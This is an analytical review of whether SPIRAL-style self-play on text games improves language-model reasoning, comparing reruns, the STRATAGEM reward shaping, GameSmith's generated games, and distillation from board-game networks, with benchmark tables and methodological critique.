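Liu and colleagues report that performance levels off after extended training. The games may be partly responsible. Noughts and crosses always ends in a draw between perfect players, and a good Kuhn Poker player soon has nothing left to learn, so a stronger opponent cannot keep making either game harder. Liu and colleagues have not tested SPIRAL on more complex games. Each experiment took about 25 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 200 GPU-hours, so a run that picked winners by coin toss should need about the same computing time.

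## Do the gains hold up in other studies?

The gains hold up only partly. When another group reran SPIRAL, the average score rose by 4.4 points, less than half the gain that Liu and colleagues report. In a larger study, most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model, and ordinary reasoning problems worked about as well as SPIRAL's three games.

### A rerun of SPIRAL

In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) repeated SPIRAL's training of Qwen3-4B-Base with its published code, as a baseline for their own method. The model's average on SPIRAL's eight tests rose from 33.1 to 37.5. Half of that rise came from Minerva Math, a set of 272 university-level questions, where the score rose from 24.3 to 42.3. The other seven scores rose by an average of 2.5 points, though the score on AMC 2023 fell from 50 to 45. On HumanEval, a programming test that Liu and colleagues did not use,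 the score rose from 67.9 to 77.4.

The closest comparison is with the first version of the SPIRAL paper, from June 2025. Its scores for the untrained model match those in *STRATAGEM* to the decimal on all eight tests, so Feng and colleagues probably copied them. In that version, training on the three games brought the average to 42.3, 4.8 points above the rerun.

Most of the gap comes from a ten-problem difference across three competition tests. AMC 2023 has 40 problems, and the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, a harder competition, have 30 each. Every score on these tests corresponds to a whole number of problems, which suggests that the model had one attempt at each problem. Of the 100 problems, the untrained model solved 24, the original SPIRAL model 33 and the rerun 23. Luck could explain part of that difference, but the three tests make up three-eighths of the average.

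The model from the rerun was also a weaker player. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, it won 15% of its games of Snake, 76% of Pig Dice and 72% of Truth and Deception, none of which it had trained on. Liu and colleagues report 31.6%, 99.8% and 84.0% for their model. Feng and colleagues played only ten matches of each game, so their figures are rough. Still, their model may have learned less from the games, rather than learning as much and transferring less of it.

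A difference in set-up could be responsible. Both groups trained for the same number of steps with 128 samples per step, but Feng and colleagues used about 60 GPU-hours (two A100s for about 30 hours), far less than SPIRAL's 200 GPU-hours on faster H100s. They may have used a different limit on the length of the model's reasoning, or changed some other setting that affects computing time. Researchers also have less reason to tune a baseline than the method they are proposing.

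### The starting score varies too

| Study | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | Eight-test average, before | Eight-test average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, June 2025 | 65.8 | 74.2 | 33.1 | 42.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, March 2026 | 73.4 | 78.2 | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| Feng and colleagues, rerun | 65.8 | 71.0 | 33.1 | 37.5 |

All three rows describe the same untrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, but its score on MATH-500 differs by 7.6 points between the two versions of the SPIRAL paper. If the higher figure is right, the model in the rerun got worse at MATH-500 during training.

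Liu and colleagues seem to have changed how they tested the untrained model. In the June 2025 version, they put worked examples in its prompt. In the later version, they mark only the GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro scores as obtained that way, and those two scores are the same in both versions. The trained model's scores also rose between versions, so the average gain changed little, from 9.2 points to 10.5.

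In the GameSmith study, Li and colleagues measured an even lower starting score of 63.2 on MATH-500. After the model had imitated a stronger model playing SPIRAL's three games, it scored 73.4, which is 10.2 points higher. The March 2026 version of SPIRAL reports the same 73.4 for the model before any training, so comparing scores across papers is unreliable.

### Rewarding general reasoning

Feng and colleagues argue that SPIRAL transfers poorly because it rewards only winning. A player who wins with a rule of thumb about kings and queens gets the same reward as one who works out the expected value of each choice. In their method, GPT-4 reads a sample of the games and gives each record two scores. The first, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract, structured and principled the reasoning is. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts to the opponent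 and builds on earlier turns. Training then replaces SPIRAL's advantage *A* with

$$A' = \varphi A + 0.2\,\psi$$

A win with an advantage of +0.8 keeps its full weight if φ is 1, and the first term disappears if φ is 0. φ scales losses in the same way, so a general argument that loses gets the full penalty, while a rule of thumb that loses gets none. The first term therefore favours general reasoning only if such reasoning tends to win. The second term rewards reasoning that GPT-4 rates as good, whatever the result.

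With this method, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 43.3 on the eight tests, compared with 37.5 in the SPIRAL rerun and 40.8 without the ψ term. Feng and colleagues tried five weights for ψ, with averages from 38.9 to 43.3, and kept the one that did best on these same tests, so 43.3 is probably a slight overestimate. It is also only a point above SPIRAL's own June 2025 result and slightly below its March 2026 result, so the method's gain over the rerun may be mostly due to the rerun being a weak baseline.

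When the model trained on only one game, poker again gave the highest average, at 42.0, compared with 40.7 for noughts and crosses and 40.4 for negotiation. Liu and colleagues found the same order, though the last two averages here are too close to mean much.

Five human raters also scored the reasoning in a sample of games, without knowing which model had written it. On a five-point scale for abstraction, the untrained model averaged 2.48, SPIRAL 3.24 and the new method 4.06. The SPIRAL score supports Liu and colleagues, because no judge had rewarded that model for sounding general. But the raters scored only reasoning in games, so the result does not show that more abstract reasoning improved the model's mathematics.

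Scoring the games with GPT-4 costs about $100 per run. It also brings a stronger model back into the training, which SPIRAL avoided. Feng and colleagues found that scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash largely agreed with GPT-4's on about 200 games, so the scores don't just reflect one model's quirks. But the student could still be learning a writing style that strong models score highly.

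They also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which already follows instructions. Their method beat SPIRAL on all five tests they list, including by 7.5 points on AMC 2023 and 0.3 points on HumanEval. The comparison leaves out the model's scores before training, so we can't tell from it whether either method helped.

### How GameSmith makes new games

SPIRAL's three small games may be too few. When Li and colleagues trained models on them by self-play, the share of draws rose from 7% to 25% for Qwen3-4B-Base and to about 30% for three other models. GameSmith therefore uses GPT-5 to write new games.

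GPT-5 first writes the rules, then programs the parts specific to the game, such as which moves are legal and who has won. The rest comes from one of three templates based on SPIRAL's three games. The template hides private information and assigns the rewards, so a mistake by GPT-5 cannot make both players win. In one of the new games, both players place the same mark and whoever completes a line loses. In another, the winner is the player whose cards add up closest to a target without exceeding it.

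A program can run without errors and still implement the wrong game. Most of GameSmith's checks therefore play the same moves in two versions of a game and compare what happens. If the second version only renames the symbols, the result must stay the same. If it changes a rule, at least one result must change. If it replaces the opponent's hidden cards, the player must see no difference before the showdown.

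In another check, two simple programs play the game, each maximizing its own score. Li and colleagues added this check after finding a trading game in which every available swap hurt one side. Random players still traded, but players maximizing their own scores never did, so their games always ended in a draw.

Qwen3-32B then programs the same game from the written rules, without seeing GPT-5's code, and the two programs must agree on the results. To test the checks, Li and colleagues put 30 faults into SPIRAL's games, and the checks caught all of them. Only the comparison with the second program caught the three faults that swapped winner and loser. The researchers also read the rules and code of ten accepted games. The code matched the rules exactly in eight games and differed in small ways in the other two.

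GPT-5 proposed 80 games, and 26 of them entered the collection. With SPIRAL's three, the collection has 29 games in 336 variants, which differ in symbols, rules and size.

### Do games teach more than other problems?

Li and colleagues had Qwen3-32B play the games against itself and trained smaller models to imitate it. For comparison, they also had Qwen3-32B solve problems in logic, spatial reasoning and competition mathematics, and kept only the correct solutions. Another training set contained Qwen3-32B's game moves without its reasoning. All the other sets had the same number of tokens. The table gives averages over 13 tests, five of them in mathematics.

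| Model | Before | Moves without reasoning | Non-game problems | SPIRAL's 3 games | GameSmith's 29 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 28.8 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 13.3 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 8.4 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 17.7 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 |

On Qwen3-4B-Base, SPIRAL's games added 15.1 points and the non-game problems added 15.3. The student apparently learned mainly from how the teacher reasoned, and it mattered little whether the subject was poker or logic puzzles.

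The larger collection of games did better than the non-game problems on three of the four models, by 1.7 to 3.3 points. It even did better in mathematics, although competition problems made up 43% of the non-game set. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average over the five mathematics tests was 45.7 after training on GameSmith's games and 40.6 after training on the non-game problems. Li and colleagues point out that many of the new card and trading games require arithmetic. That may explain why these games did better than SPIRAL's, but it hardly explains why they did better than mathematics problems. Another possible explanation is that models trained on long mathematical solutions reached the tests' limit of 8,192 tokens more often.

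Mistral-Nemo is the exception. SPIRAL's games slightly lowered its average and cut its mathematics score from 16.1 to 12.3, while the non-game problems raised its average by 10.6 points. Its GPQA-Diamond score fell from 32.2 to 16.9 after the games. Guessing among the four options would give 25, so the model probably often failed to give a readable answer. GLM-4-9B gained 8.4 points from SPIRAL's games, so the benefit is not confined to Qwen, but it does not extend to every model that can follow instructions.

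The poor scores after training on moves alone show that the teacher's reasoning matters. But much of the gain could still have come from answer format, because training on moves alone also taught the models to stop reasoning. After this training, Qwen3-4B-Base began 99.9% of its answers with the final result.

Even so, it beat the untrained model on three of the 13 tests. On GPQA-Diamond it scored 37.0, compared with 33.6 before training and 38.0 after training on GameSmith's games with the reasoning included. On logic puzzles about the order of three objects, it rose from 51.1 to 64.0. Since it answers at once, it has hardly become better at reasoning. The untrained model probably got more answers right than its score reflects but failed to box them.

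### What self-play added

Li and colleagues then had each student play against itself. SPIRAL's separate averages work poorly when there are hundreds of variants and the model plays each only a few times. GameSmith instead combines two estimates of the expected result:

$$b = \frac{n\bar{y} + \kappa m}{n + \kappa}$$

Here *ȳ* is the average result for the same seat in *n* other games of that variant in the current batch. The prediction *m* is based on the variant's rules and size and on results from the whole collection. The main runs set both *n* and κ to 4, so the two estimates have equal weight. If the first player won three of the other four games and lost one, *ȳ* is +0.5. With a prediction of +0.1, the baseline return is +0.3, and a win has an advantage of +0.7.

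When GameSmith computes a move's advantage, it also subtracts half the estimated value of the position before the move, so moves in nearly won games get less credit. If the player was already far ahead, with a value of +0.8, the advantage falls to +0.3.

| Model | SPIRAL's games: imitation | SPIRAL's games: then self-play | GameSmith: imitation | GameSmith: then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 60.6 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
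| Qwen3-8B-Base | 68.4 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 42.7 | 42.9 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 62.7 | 63.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Self-play added 0.2 to 1.9 points with SPIRAL's games and rule, and 0.3 to 2.8 points with GameSmith's games and rule. With GameSmith's games and SPIRAL's rule, the change ranged from −0.6 to +1.7 points, so adding games reliably helped self-play only with GameSmith's rule. On Qwen3-4B-Base, imitation accounts for 88% of GameSmith's total gain.

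The smaller gains may be noise. Two GameSmith runs that differed only in how they set κ were up to 1.7 points apart at the same stage of training. The self-play scores also come from selected stages of each run, while the imitation scores come from the end of training. Picking a good stage out of several tends to overstate the improvement.

Before self-play began, the students had already learned by imitation to follow the rules, finish their answers and reason somewhat like a 32-billion-parameter model, so these figures do not measure what self-play would do for an untouched base model. If self-play mainly draws out abilities that a base model already has, imitation would have drawn out many of them first. SPIRAL's gain of 10.5 points and GameSmith's gain of 2.4 on the same model are therefore compatible. To separate the effects of imitation and self-play, Li and colleagues would need to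 start self-play on the same games from the base model and use the same 13 tests.

Their results show that self-play adds little once a good teacher is available, at least for models with up to 12 billion parameters. Feng and colleagues trained only 4-billion-parameter models.

### More games, or more records of each?

Adding more games helped more than adding more game records. With the number of records fixed, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 59.1 after imitating play in four games and 63.5 after 23. The largest step came between four and eight games. With all 29 games, the average rose to 62.3 by about 1,000 records and then stayed flat. The main experiment used 8,208 records and reached 62.5.

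Such a quick rise is easier to explain if the model is adopting a way of working than if it is slowly building new skills. The first four games also gave a 13.6-point improvement over the base model, and the next 19 added only 4.4 points. These experiments used only imitation, so they don't show whether self-play would level off as early.

### Transfer without self-play by the language model

Competition may not be necessary either. Liu and colleagues cite *Play to Generalize* (2025), in which Xie and colleagues trained a model, ViGaL, on single-player visual games and reported that it improved at mathematics without any mathematics training. If that holds for text games too, an opponent is only one way to provide useful practice. On the other hand, Li and colleagues cite *MARSHAL*, by Yuan and colleagues (2026), as another case where self-play on hand-written text games transferred.

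In another approach, a specialized program plays against itself during training, instead of the language model. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained networks similar to DeepMind's MuZero to play board games against themselves. For each position, the network runs 50 simulations of how play might continue and chooses a move. Another program checks every move against the rules, then writes out the choice, an alternative and, where available, the opponent's likely reply. The language model learns from these texts and from simple questions about the board, such as which moves are legal.

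Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on six mathematics tests nevertheless rose from 24.1 to 36.6, and its win rate on games it had not trained on rose from 15% to 45%. Molfetta and colleagues note that the size of the gain depends on the model. The result is hard to attribute to mathematical knowledge from the teacher, since a board-game network has none. The texts could have taught the model to compare options carefully, or just to finish its reasoning and box its answer. Either way, a language model can improve at mathematics after training on games without self-play.
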